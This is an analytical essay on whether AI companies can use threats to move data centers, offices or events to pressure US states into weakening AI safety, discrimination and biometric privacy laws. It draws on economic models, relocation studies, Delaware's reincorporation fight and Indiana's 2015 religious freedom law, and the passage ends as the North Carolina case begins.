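# Can AI Firms Use Data Center and Headquarters Siting to Discipline State AI Laws?

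## What a siting threat is and which state AI laws it could target

A siting threat is a warning, open or implied, that a company will move or withhold facilities, jobs or events because of a law. The question here is whether AI companies can use such threats to weaken or block US state AI laws. In February 2026, the data center industry warned Illinois lawmakers that the state's biometric privacy law was sending billions of dollars of projects to neighboring states, according to The Real Deal's *AI giants warn Illinois privacy law could push data centers to neighboring states* (2026).

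Companies aim these warnings at states because states have written most U.S. AI law. Congress had stalled on federal rules as of June 2026, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy 2026, Associated Press). State legislators of both parties went ahead with AI rules despite a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to restrict some federal grants.

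A company can also fight a state law by lobbying, suing, or asking the federal government to override it, which lawyers call preemption. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the challenge was still pending in May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A siting threat differs from these methods because it requires no court or ally in Congress, only a governor or legislature that wants to keep the jobs and tax revenue.

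### What a firm can withhold

A siting threat usually involves a headquarters, staff, data centers or events, which differ considerably in value to a state. A headquarters brings senior jobs, the income tax on those salaries, and some prestige. The rest of the staff may matter more, since a firm can move its official head office and a few executives while leaving most of its engineers where they are.

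Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run online services and AI models, are nearly the opposite. They employ many people during construction but relatively few afterwards, so a state or county mostly gains construction wages and property tax. When Illinois considered freezing its tax incentives for data centers, critics warned in a document quoted by the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, that the freeze would send "construction payrolls and tax base" to neighboring states. A conference or other event is the smallest of the four and the easiest to move, and it brings a few days of hotel and restaurant business.

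A firm can carry out the threat by relocating, withholding expansion, or cancelling an event. Relocation means moving something that already stands in the state. Withheld expansion means not building or hiring where the firm otherwise would have. Rather than cancel, an event organizer may hold this year's event and book another city for the next.

A relocation is easy to verify because the firm announces it, files new papers and gives up a lease. A withheld expansion is much harder to verify. Only the firm knows whether it would have built there under a different law, and it also had to consider electricity prices, land, taxes and local opposition. An outsider would see no building whether the law deterred the firm or the firm was never interested. This difficulty matters for AI because the largest sums under discussion are for data centers that nobody has built yet.

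It also matters who makes the threat. The Illinois warning came from the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A trade group can describe what its members are likely to do, but it has no project of its own to cancel and cannot promise that any member will build once the law changes.

In a service withdrawal, by contrast, a firm stops selling a product to a state's residents, wherever its offices and machines are. A company can withdraw a service from a state and still put buildings there. In May 2022 Meta switched off some augmented-reality effects, such as face filters, for Instagram and Facebook users in Illinois and Texas, both of which have biometric privacy laws. It did not leave Illinois, where DeKalb County, west of Chicago, has approved nearly 3 million square feet of data center space for projects linked to Meta and other large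 technology firms, according to The Real Deal.

Industry representatives do not always distinguish siting threats from threats to withdraw a service. Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, complained to Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, that the biometric law "deters companies from rolling out useful technology in Illinois." That claim is about products, and whether it is true does not depend on where companies build data centers. A firm that withdraws a service loses its customers in the state, and they lose the product, whereas a siting threat hurts workers, landowners and the public budget.

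### Why one company's office and machines may lie in different states

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months.

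A training data center houses those chips, and it differs from the ordinary data centers that most states already have. In Illinois, most data centers are buildings that many organizations share, with close links to telecommunications and cloud providers (Castilho, 2026, *Battle over data centers in Illinois pits consumer costs vs. state competitiveness*). These centers benefit from being near their customers and a big city's network hubs. A training center needs a great deal of electricity and land, and it can be hundreds of miles from anyone who uses the finished model. The number of data centers in a state is therefore weak evidence of whether AI developers train models there.

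Unlike a data center, a headquarters holds a firm's management and often much of its research staff. Firms therefore tend to locate it where researchers already live, which for AI has mostly meant the San Francisco Bay Area.

As a result, one company's operations can be spread across several states. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco but trains its Claude models partly at a complex near South Bend, Indiana. Amazon, a Seattle company, owns the complex and is spending $26 billion on it. California could lose Anthropic's offices but not the Indiana machines. Indiana could lose the machines, though Amazon would have a large say because it owns them and could rent them to someone else. A state with neither offices nor machines could lose only future projects.

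So "the company will leave" is too vague to assess without knowing which company it is, what it would take away, and whether it owns it.

### The state laws at issue

Six statutes in four states come up in these disputes. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 are safety rules, meaning legal duties meant to prevent severe harm from AI. The other three concern discrimination or privacy.

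| Law | Subject | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Safety | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
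| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety | The same duties as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Colorado AI Act (2024, replaced before it took effect) | Discrimination | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems | Counts as a deceptive trade practice; up to $20,000 per violation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Automated decisions about consumers | Tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them | Falls under the same consumer protection law as the 2024 act |
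| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Privacy | Obtain informed consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and the like | Private lawsuits; $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one |

The three safety laws closely resemble one another and share whole paragraphs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California statute, contains the definitions that the other two states later adopted. A "frontier model" is one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by July 2026, but cites projections of about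 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

These laws address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

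All three laws require a large developer to write and publish its own framework for measuring and reducing catastrophic risk, and then to follow it, but none sets how safe a model has to be. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The laws differ mainly in how fast the developer must report incidents and in who checks its work. Only Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an outside auditor. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

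New York's law was originally tougher. Lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's, and Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Under the amendment, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

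Colorado's laws address a different worry, that software will treat people unfairly when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The 2024 act required developers of such systems to use reasonable care and to give information to the businesses that use them (Tech Policy Press, *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024). Only the attorney general could enforce it (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The replacement, which Governor Polis signed on May 14, 2026, drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The remaining provisions mostly cover disclosure, documentation and consumer rights.

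Unlike the other laws, the Illinois privacy act is much older than the current AI industry and can apply to any private company that scans faces or fingerprints. It has also cost technology companies far more than the safety laws are likely to. Since 2020, Meta, Google and TikTok's parent company have paid a total of $842 million to settle privacy claims in Illinois, according to The Real Deal, although Castilho adds that lawmakers sharply limited the damages in 2024.

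The largest fine for a first violation under any of the three safety laws is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger developers. A fine of that size seems very unlikely to drive a headquarters out of a state by itself. A developer might still dislike the audits and disclosures, or fear that a mild law will become stricter. But the privacy act gives firms a much stronger financial reason to stay away than any of the safety laws does.

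If a siting threat changes Colorado's discrimination law or the Illinois privacy act, that is some evidence that siting threats can work. It does not show that the same threat would work against a safety rule. Safety rules impose lighter duties on fewer firms and, on Crowell & Moring's reading, apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use.

### Three tests for a siting threat

A threat is credible when the other side believes it because carrying it out would serve the firm better than backing down. Judging that requires knowing what the firm has invested in the state, how much of that it could never recover by leaving, and whether the move would free it from the law at all. It also helps to know the firm's exact words, since people can check in June whether a firm that said "We will close the Denver office in June" did so, but a firm that says only "This law is bad for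 investment" hasn't committed to doing anything.

The easiest test is whether the law changed, since anyone can compare two texts. A legislature can repeal a law, narrow it, delay it or cut its penalties, and a governor can veto a bill. The details matter because a statute may keep its name but lose its main duty, much as Colorado's did, or it may lose only a minor provision.

Most stories about corporate pressure are weakest at showing that the threat caused the change, because a state that retreats after a threat seems to have done so because of it, even when something else was responsible. New York cut its penalties tenfold as part of a package to match California's law, so the wish for uniform rules would explain the cut without any company threatening to leave. In Utah, Levy reported, a bill modeled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a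 one-sentence memo opposing it. If an AI company had threatened to cancel a Utah data center that same week, it could have claimed credit for stopping the bill.

Good evidence on this last test would be lawmakers citing the threat to explain their votes, or a draft that changed soon after the threat in the provision the firm had complained about. A similar state that faced no threat and kept its law would also help. Such evidence is often missing, and the known cases are probably not a representative sample. A firm may threaten a state privately, and if a sponsor drops a bill after a phone call, there is no revised text to compare. Public threats may therefore come disproportionately from disputes in which private talks had already failed.

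## When a threat to leave a state should work

When a firm threatens to leave a state, publicly or privately, the governor has to guess whether the threat is serious and then weigh the jobs and taxes at risk against the value of the law.

### A simple model of the threat

Call the cost of complying with the law C and the cost of moving M. Moving may free the firm from all of C, some of it or none, so let s be the share of C that moving avoids, a number between 0 and 1. A firm that carries out one threat may also get its way more easily in later disputes, because other lawmakers will believe it. Call the value of that reputation R. The firm gains from carrying out its threat if

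s × C + R > M

On the other side, let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the firm will go, L the state's loss if it does, and B the value the state puts on the law. The state yields if

p × L > B

In an invented example, complying would cost the firm $40 million, moving would cost $30 million, and the reputation is worth $5 million. The state values the law at $60 million and would lose $200 million if the firm left, so it yields if it thinks the chance of the firm leaving is above 30%.

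| | Moving escapes the law (s = 1) | Moving changes nothing (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain from leaving | 40 + 5 = $45 million | 0 + 5 = $5 million |
| Cost of moving | $30 million | $30 million |
| Firm's better choice | Leave | Stay |
| State's estimate of the chance (p) | 80% | 10% |
| State's expected loss | $160 million | $20 million |
| Value of the law | $60 million | $60 million |
| State's better choice | Yield | Keep the law |

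The firm's size, the law's cost to the firm, and the state's potential loss are unchanged in the right-hand column. Only s differs, and that changes the state's guess about what the firm will do. With these numbers, the firm gains by leaving once s exceeds 0.625.

The guess stays above zero in the right-hand column because officials can't see the firm's accounts. A chief executive may also leave out of anger, or may have planned to go anyway.

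That last possibility is a problem for the state's formula, which assumes that the firm will stay if the state yields. Suppose the firm has an 80% chance of leaving if the law stays and a 60% chance if it is repealed, because electricity is cheaper in a neighboring state. Repeal then lowers the chance of departure by only 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth $40 million to the state, which is less than the law is worth, so the state should keep the law even though the firm will very probably leave.

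R is the hardest term to measure. It should be largest for a firm that expects the same fight in many states, as AI developers do, but it could be negative if leaving annoys customers or staff. The state's reputation matters too, because other firms may try the same thing if it yields once. A careful governor would count that as part of B.

### Laws that a firm cannot escape by moving

The value of s depends on what the law regulates. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) distinguishes process standards, which govern how a firm makes something, from product standards, which govern what it sells. A limit on factory smoke is a process standard, and a firm can escape it by moving the factory. A limit on the exhaust of cars sold in the state is a product standard, which a carmaker can escape only by no longer selling cars there, even if it moves its plant.

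In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how firms comply with a state's rules if its market is large enough, and may then sell the compliant product everywhere because making two versions costs more than making one. He named this the California effect, after the state's rules on car emissions. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) recounts that California introduced those rules in 1967 and that they became the basis for later federal standards.

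In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), a book about the European Union, law professor Anu Bradford set out five conditions for one market's rules to spread to others. The market must be large, and its government must want strict rules and have the staff and expertise to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as money in a bank account. Finally, the firm must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version of its product for that market.

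The condition about things that can't leave roughly means that s is near zero. The condition about separate versions concerns whether people elsewhere benefit from the rule. A software company can sometimes treat individual states differently, as Meta did when it switched off face filters in Illinois and Texas. But wherever it put its offices, it would still have to obey the Illinois law in Illinois or give up the feature there. So a siting threat can be empty even where the California effect fails.

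If Crowell & Moring is right about which developers the state AI safety laws cover, those laws work like product standards, and s is close to zero.

### How building weakens the firm's position

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described how bargaining power shifts over the life of an investment, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company digs, the host government needs it and offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine it cannot move, the government can raise taxes or demand a new contract.

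In the model, building a facility raises M. Suppose a firm can build a $500 million facility in either of two states, and the next-best site costs $10 million more. Before construction, M is $10 million. With the earlier values for C and R, and with s = 1, the firm gains $45 million by going elsewhere, so its threat is credible. After construction, replacing the facility elsewhere would cost another $510 million, less the value of whatever the firm could sell or move. It could move the computer chips but not the building or its grid connection, and its threat is probably no longer credible.

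An American state has less freedom than the host governments Vernon described. It can't seize a data center without paying for it, and a company can negotiate a long tax agreement before it builds. But neither protection normally stops the legislature from passing a new safety or privacy law.

Firms also build in stages. A company that has finished two buildings and planned four more can still threaten to put the four in another state, but it has lost most of the leverage it had from the first two. Siting threats should therefore mostly concern projects that firms have not started.

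An office has few fixed machines, but some of its engineers will resign rather than move, so M has to include the cost of replacing them.

### How readily firms move

The best evidence on these terms comes from taxes, because states change their rates often and the Census Bureau tracks individual workplaces. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh 2019) follows firms with at least 100 employees and workplaces in two or more states from 1977 to 2011, a total of 647,000 firm-years.

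Giroud and Rauh compared two kinds of firm in the same state: ordinary corporations, which pay the state's corporate tax, and partnerships and similar businesses, whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits. When the corporate rate went up, only the ordinary corporations shrank. If a weak economy were driving firms away, both kinds should have shrunk. A simple comparison of high-tax and low-tax states would mislead, since a state may raise taxes because its economy is already in trouble.

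A one-percentage-point rise in the corporate tax rate cut the number of a corporation's workplaces in the state by about 0.5%. Employment at existing workplaces fell by about 0.4%. About half of the total effect came from firms shifting activity to other states where they already operated. The rest came from activity that ended or moved abroad.

The average corporate tax rate in the data was 6.85%. Raising the rate by one percentage point would cost a firm with $1 billion of profit taxed in the state $10 million a year, ten times the largest fine for a first violation under the three state AI safety laws. Complying with those laws will also cost money, but that cost would have to be very large to match even a modest tax increase, and most firms barely respond to such increases.

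The same study also tests s fairly directly. States use a formula to decide how much of a multistate firm's profit to tax. Some give equal weight to the firm's sales, payroll and property in the state, while others count only sales. Where only sales count, moving a plant across the border saves little tax. In those states, a one-point rise in the tax rate cut workplaces by 0.21%, compared with 0.67% in states that gave sales one-third of the weight. So firms moved about a third as much when moving saved them little. The smaller figure isn't zero, perhaps because some businesses have to be near their customers. Giroud and Rauh also couldn't see where each firm made its sales, so the test is less exact than it looks.

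These numbers may not apply directly to AI. The sample excludes decisions by new firms and covers firms already operating in several states, which can shift work more cheaply than most. Over ten years the response was more than twice as large, though Giroud and Rauh warn that this estimate needs much stronger assumptions. Industries less tied to particular places also reacted more, and a training data center seems likely to resemble them, while a research office in San Francisco probably doesn't.

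Tax breaks provide a second kind of evidence. Companies often tell a state that they will build there only if they get one. In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik (2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. At least three-quarters would have made a similar choice without an incentive. The share of firms whose decisions changed may be even lower, because many of the studies are biased toward finding that incentives work.

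If a new law costs a firm about as much as a typical tax break is worth, the law should affect siting about as little as the tax break does. This is an analogy, because Bartik studied payments, not regulations, and a very large data center subsidy may well tip more decisions than a typical one. Still, a legislature that believed every firm's claim that a law decided its location would probably be wrong most of the time.

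Both studies measure what firms did, not what they threatened. If a firm threatened to leave, the state repealed the law, and the firm stayed, neither study would show anything unusual.

### Whether competition between states weakens their laws

A state that gives in may still be right to do so if the law did its residents more harm than good. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1950s about whether competition between governments leads them to make better or worse rules.

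The optimistic view starts with Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout asked how a government could find out what public services people want when anyone who admits to wanting a beach may have to pay for it. He answered that people reveal their wishes by moving. One town offers good schools and high taxes, another offers a golf course, and each household picks the package it likes best.

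Tiebout's model works perfectly only if people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from, and if one town's policies don't affect its neighbors. Tiebout also set aside jobs by assuming that everyone lives on dividends, and he made two assumptions about each town's best size. He knew that the cost of moving makes the result less efficient, and he wrote that his argument applies "with less force" to states.

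Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, later showed that a rigorous version of the theory gives an efficient result only under assumptions that make public services essentially private goods. Under more general assumptions, the result may be inefficient, or there may be no stable outcome.

Tiebout's theory offers little support for siting threats. It concerns households choosing the services they want for themselves. A company that threatens to leave over a safety law shows its own preference, and the people the law protects may want the opposite. The theory also leaves out jobs, which the company is threatening to take away.

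Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* brought jobs into the theory in 1988. It models many small jurisdictions that compete for investment by setting a tax rate on capital and a standard for environmental quality. More investment raises wages, but to attract it residents must accept lower taxes on capital or dirtier air. If the residents are alike and decide by majority vote, they choose a net tax of zero, where firms pay just enough to cover the services they use. They tighten the environmental standard until a little more clean air is worth exactly the wages it costs them. Both choices are also best for society, so there is no race to the bottom in this model.

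The result does not hold if jurisdictions tax capital at more than the cost of serving it. Each new plant then brings in revenue on top of wages, which gives officials a reason to accept more pollution than residents would otherwise tolerate. A county that expects large property tax payments from a data center is in this position. The result also fails when residents differ, as when some earn wages from the new plant and others only bear its pollution. Kunce and Shogren (2005) went further in *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation* and argued that the efficient result is itself unlikely.

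In 1992, Revesz, a law professor, used this work to attack the standard case for federal environmental law. His 1997 article restates the argument and answers four critics. He compares a state to a seller of the right to locate there, and asks why competition among states should be harmful when competition among sellers of ordinary goods is usually healthy. He accepts that states sometimes behave strategically and end up with bad rules, but says those rules could as easily be too strict as too lax. He also argues that if the federal government took over environmental standards, states would compete by cutting something else, such as taxes or other regulations.

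Revesz concedes that a firm large enough to influence the terms it gets can extract a standard that is too weak. He cites a model by James Brander in which this happens when two states compete for a single firm. Oates and Schwab assumed many investors and many small jurisdictions. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models or the largest data centers, so two governors bidding for one project are closer to Brander's case.

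Kirsten Engel, another law professor, surveyed state environmental regulators. Revesz reports that nearly a third of them said their state had changed a standard because another state's was looser, and that a substantial minority of states had relaxed standards to attract industry. Yet other studies found that environmental rules had little influence on where firms located. Engel concluded that states were giving up clean air and getting almost nothing for it, which in the model's terms means that officials were overestimating p.

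Revesz replied that the old standards may have been too strict, in which case relaxing them was an improvement. He also pointed out that a small influence on location isn't zero and that Engel hadn't asked specifically about decisions to expand. These are fair points, but they don't resolve her main worry, because a threat can still change a law if officials believe it, even when the model implies that the firm wouldn't leave.

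Swire, another critic, recalled that around 1970 many people thought the states had failed badly on the environment. Oates's review of the evidence suggests that this reputation was partly undeserved. About 82 local air pollution programs existed by 1956, and smoke and soot had been declining nationally since the late 1940s, long before the federal Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. Other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide, kept rising until 1970.

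The Reagan administration later created something like an experiment when it returned much of environmental policy to the states. Oates reviewed three studies covering those years, and none found a race to the bottom. In one, Fredriksson and Millimet found that states spent more on reducing pollution when their neighbors tightened their rules, but did not spend less when their neighbors were lax. Still, Oates thought the theory was inconclusive and noted that hardly anyone had measured how much harm the competition does.

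Even without a race to the bottom, a state may value an AI safety law too little because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Oates says the central government should set the standard for pollution that does the same damage wherever it comes from, such as greenhouse gases. A cyberattack carried out by an AI model is similar, since the harm doesn't depend on where the developer has its offices. Illinois has a little under 4% of the US population. If a safety law protected all Americans equally, Illinois residents would get only that share of the benefit, but the state would bear nearly all of the loss if a data center went elsewhere. Revesz rightly separates this problem from the race to the bottom, but both push a governor facing a siting threat toward giving in.

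### Delaware, where leaving is cheap

A threat to leave a state should work best in corporate law. An American company can choose which state's law governs the relations among its managers, directors and shareholders by incorporating in that state, even if it does no business there. Most large public companies have chosen Delaware. Leaving requires legal paperwork and usually a shareholder vote, but no employee has to move.

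William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware in 1974 of leading a "race for the bottom." Cary argued that managers usually decide where to incorporate, so Delaware, which wanted the fees, wrote laws that favored managers at the expense of shareholders. He proposed federal minimum standards.

Roberta Romano, a law professor, disputed this in a 1985 article, *Law as a Product*. If Delaware law hurt shareholders, share prices should fall when a company moves there. Romano found that on average they rose. She also thought Delaware's dependence on incorporation fees helped companies by assuring them that the state would keep its law up to date. Lucian Bebchuk took a middle position in 1992, arguing that competition works for much of corporate law but fails where managers or controlling shareholders can enrich themselves at the expense of other shareholders.

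Romano has better evidence than Cary, who had little beyond the incentives and a list of Delaware rules he disliked. But that evidence wouldn't help an AI company defend a siting threat. Shareholders can sell their shares, and managers can see from the share price what investors think of the law. Most people who might be hurt in an AI-assisted attack have no such way to make the company take notice.

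The modern test came after January 2024, when a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, struck down Elon Musk's roughly $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk urged companies to incorporate elsewhere, and SpaceX and Tesla moved their incorporation to Texas that year. Early in 2025, Meta was reportedly considering leaving too. Lawyers began to call the trend "DExit."

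In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which protects deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Such a deal is safe from damages and court orders if an informed committee of disinterested directors, the disinterested minority shareholders, or in some cases both, approve it (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026), *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*). The act also limits shareholders' demands to see company records (Cooley (2026), *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!*). An investor in Clearway Energy challenged the act, but the state's Supreme Court upheld both the protections and their retroactive effect on February 27, 2026 (Bell, Kristy and colleagues (2026), *Open for Business*).

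Almost every term in the model favored the companies. M was small. For future conduct, s was close to 1, because Delaware's corporate law no longer governs a company that reincorporates in Texas. B was probably also small, because most of the shareholders the old rules protected live and vote in other states.

The loss from any single departure was also small. Delaware caps its annual franchise tax, the fee it charges companies for being incorporated there, at $250,000 for the largest companies. If a hundred of them left, the state would lose at most $25 million a year in that tax. Tesla's departure mattered mainly because others might follow, and Delaware had reason to fear a general exodus. Franchise taxes and related fees supply about a quarter of the state's general revenue, and many Wilmington lawyers make their living from corporate cases.

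It is harder to say how much of SB 21 the threats explain. Cooley's lawyers write that Delaware designed the act "to counter any notion that there is a DExit wave." Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* (2026) instead describes it as a response to controversial Chancery decisions. Both can be true, because those decisions drove the companies away. But some legislators may have disliked the rulings regardless of the departures, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) describes several years of upheaval over how strictly courts should review conflicted deals. The legislature had also overruled Delaware's courts before, without a comparable run of departures. In 1986, a year after the state's Supreme Court held directors personally liable in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, it let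 companies protect directors from most such damages.

Still, the threats probably had a large effect. The companies that left objected to how Delaware courts treated powerful shareholders, and lawmakers changed that part of the law within about a year of the first well-known departures.

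## Indiana and North Carolina: boycotts that changed the law

The companies that left Delaware objected to rules that governed their own affairs. In Indiana in 2015 and North Carolina in 2016, companies withheld jobs and events over laws that cost them almost nothing directly, because they thought the laws allowed discrimination against gay and transgender people. Indiana amended its law within a week, and North Carolina partly repealed its law after a year.

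### What Indiana's law did

Governor Mike Pence signed Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act on March 26, 2015. It bars state and local government from substantially burdening a person's exercise of religion, even through a rule that applies to everyone, unless the burden is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling government interest. Congress had passed a law with the same test in 1993, and Indiana was the 20th state to pass a law of this type, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis.

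The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Enrolled Act No. 101* (2015) went further than the text of the federal law. It counted companies as persons who can exercise religion, and it let a person raise religion as a defense in a lawsuit when the government was not a party. Suppose a city bans discrimination against gay customers, and a gay couple sues a baker who refuses to make their wedding cake. The baker could argue that the ban burdened the baker's exercise of religion, and the court would have to decide whether the ban passed the test. The baker might still lose, since the court could treat preventing discrimination as a compelling interest.

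Indiana's civil rights law did not cover sexual orientation, so businesses could already turn gay customers away in most of the state, where no local ordinance banned it. The dispute was therefore partly about the act's effect in the few cities with such ordinances and partly about how it reflected on Indiana.

### The week between signing and amendment

On the day of the signing, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, announced that it was "canceling all programs that require our customers/employees to travel to Indiana," as Zillman (2015) reported in *Salesforce boycotts Indiana over fear of LGBT discrimination*. Salesforce already had a large business in the state because it had bought ExactTarget, an Indianapolis software firm, for $2.5 billion in 2013.

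Mark Emmert, then president of the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), also spoke out that day. The NCAA governs most American college sports and has its headquarters in Indianapolis, where it was about to hold the men's Final Four, the last rounds of its basketball tournament. Emmert said the law made the association worried for its athletes and staff.

Some executives criticized the law without threatening anything. One was Max Levchin, a founder of PayPal, who did not say any of his companies would stop doing business in Indiana (Fortune, 2015).

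On Saturday, March 28, Angie's List, an Indianapolis company that publishes customer reviews of local tradespeople, cancelled a $40 million expansion of its headquarters. It had expected to add 1,000 jobs over five years, according to *Indiana bill causes business uproar*. Thousands of people marched to the statehouse the same day. Pence told the Indianapolis Star that he would back some changes, but in a television interview on Sunday he declined to commit to any.

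On Monday Emmert said the NCAA would have to judge whether the law affected its future events in the state. On Tuesday the Star filled its front page with an editorial headlined "FIX THIS NOW." Pence held a news conference that morning and said lawmakers would clarify that the act "does not give businesses the right to deny services to anyone."

The withdrawals continued on Wednesday, when the Disciples of Christ, a Protestant denomination, said it would look for another city for its 2017 assembly, WFYI (2015) reported. The Mid-American Conference, a college sports league, said it would not schedule meetings or championships in Indiana until the state settled the matter. Salesforce and two other companies had pulled their sponsorship of a technology conference planned for May. Gen Con, a gaming convention, had also criticized the law. The convention draws more than 56,000 people and is worth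 over $50 million a year to Indianapolis, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Post-RFRA Perception Study Yields ‘Striking’ Results*.

The legislature passed the amendment on Thursday, April 2, largely along party lines, and Pence signed it that evening.

### What the amendment changed

Under the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Enrolled Act No. 50* (2015), the religious freedom act does not authorize a "provider" to refuse goods, services, jobs or housing to anyone because of sexual orientation, gender identity, race and several other traits. A provider also cannot use the act as a defense in a lawsuit or prosecution over such a refusal. Providers include individuals and companies, but not churches, their schools or clergy doing religious work.

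The amendment took the new defense away from the baker in the earlier example, but it gave gay customers no new right to service, so a baker in a town without an ordinance could still refuse them. Bill Oesterle, the chief executive of Angie's List, called the amendment insufficient because employers in most of Indiana could still fire someone for being gay. Lambda Legal's *Indiana Proposes Limited Fix to Discriminatory Law* called it a significant step forward that left the larger gap in protection. Democrats, who wanted a full repeal, voted against the amendment.

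Most of the large employers were satisfied. Eli Lilly, Cummins, the Indiana Chamber of Commerce and Salesforce's Indianapolis division appeared at the event announcing the amendment, according to Inside INdiana Business' *RFRA ‘Fix’ Highlights Discrimination Ban* (2015).

The evidence that outside pressure caused this change is unusually good. David Long, the Republican state senate leader, told colleagues they knew why they were acting: "Because damage has been done to our state." Mike Delph, a Republican senator who voted no, complained that "we have a gun to our head." House Speaker Brian Bosma said Pence had been actively involved in the wording, which was largely a compromise between some Republicans and business leaders, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Pence approves revision to RFRA after national furor*. The legislature also changed the provision that critics had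 attacked, a week after the criticism began.

The companies' influence is harder to separate from everyone else's, because marchers, the state's largest newspaper, the Republican mayor of Indianapolis and several governments outside Indiana were pressing for the same thing. The companies helped settle the wording, which suggests that their objections carried extra weight, but legislators may have feared the bad publicity more than the loss of any particular job.

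The publicity depended partly on timing. The Washington Times (2015) pointed out that Emmert said nothing about the upcoming women's Final Four in Tampa, even though Florida had passed a religious freedom law in 1998. The comparison isn't exact, because Florida's law lacked Indiana's clause on private lawsuits. Still, few of the other states with such laws had faced a similar reaction, and a legislature would have had trouble predicting it from the bill's text.

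### What Indiana lost

The usual estimate, that Indianapolis lost 12 conventions and $60 million, comes from Visit Indy, the city's tourism bureau. A bureau official told the Indianapolis Recorder that it asks every group that passes over the city to explain why, and that a dozen named the law as "a reason (or the reason)." WRTV's *Survey* gives the $60 million as an upper figure. Because the law may have been only one of their reasons, some of the 12 might have gone elsewhere anyway. Even the full $60 million is about 0.02% of Indiana's annual output, which was then more than $300 billion.

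A column in Howey Politics Indiana (2015) argued that the only deal the state had clearly lost was the Angie's List expansion. The columnist doubted that this was much of a loss, because the company rarely made a profit and would have received $20 million in public incentives for the expansion. Salesforce's boycott was brief, and in May 2016 the company announced 800 new jobs in Indianapolis and put its name on the city's tallest building.

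### North Carolina's House Bill 2

In February 2016, Charlotte extended its antidiscrimination ordinance to gay and transgender people and allowed transgender people to use restrooms that matched their gender identity. The state legislature responded with House Bill 2 (HB2), which Governor Pat McCrory signed on March 23.

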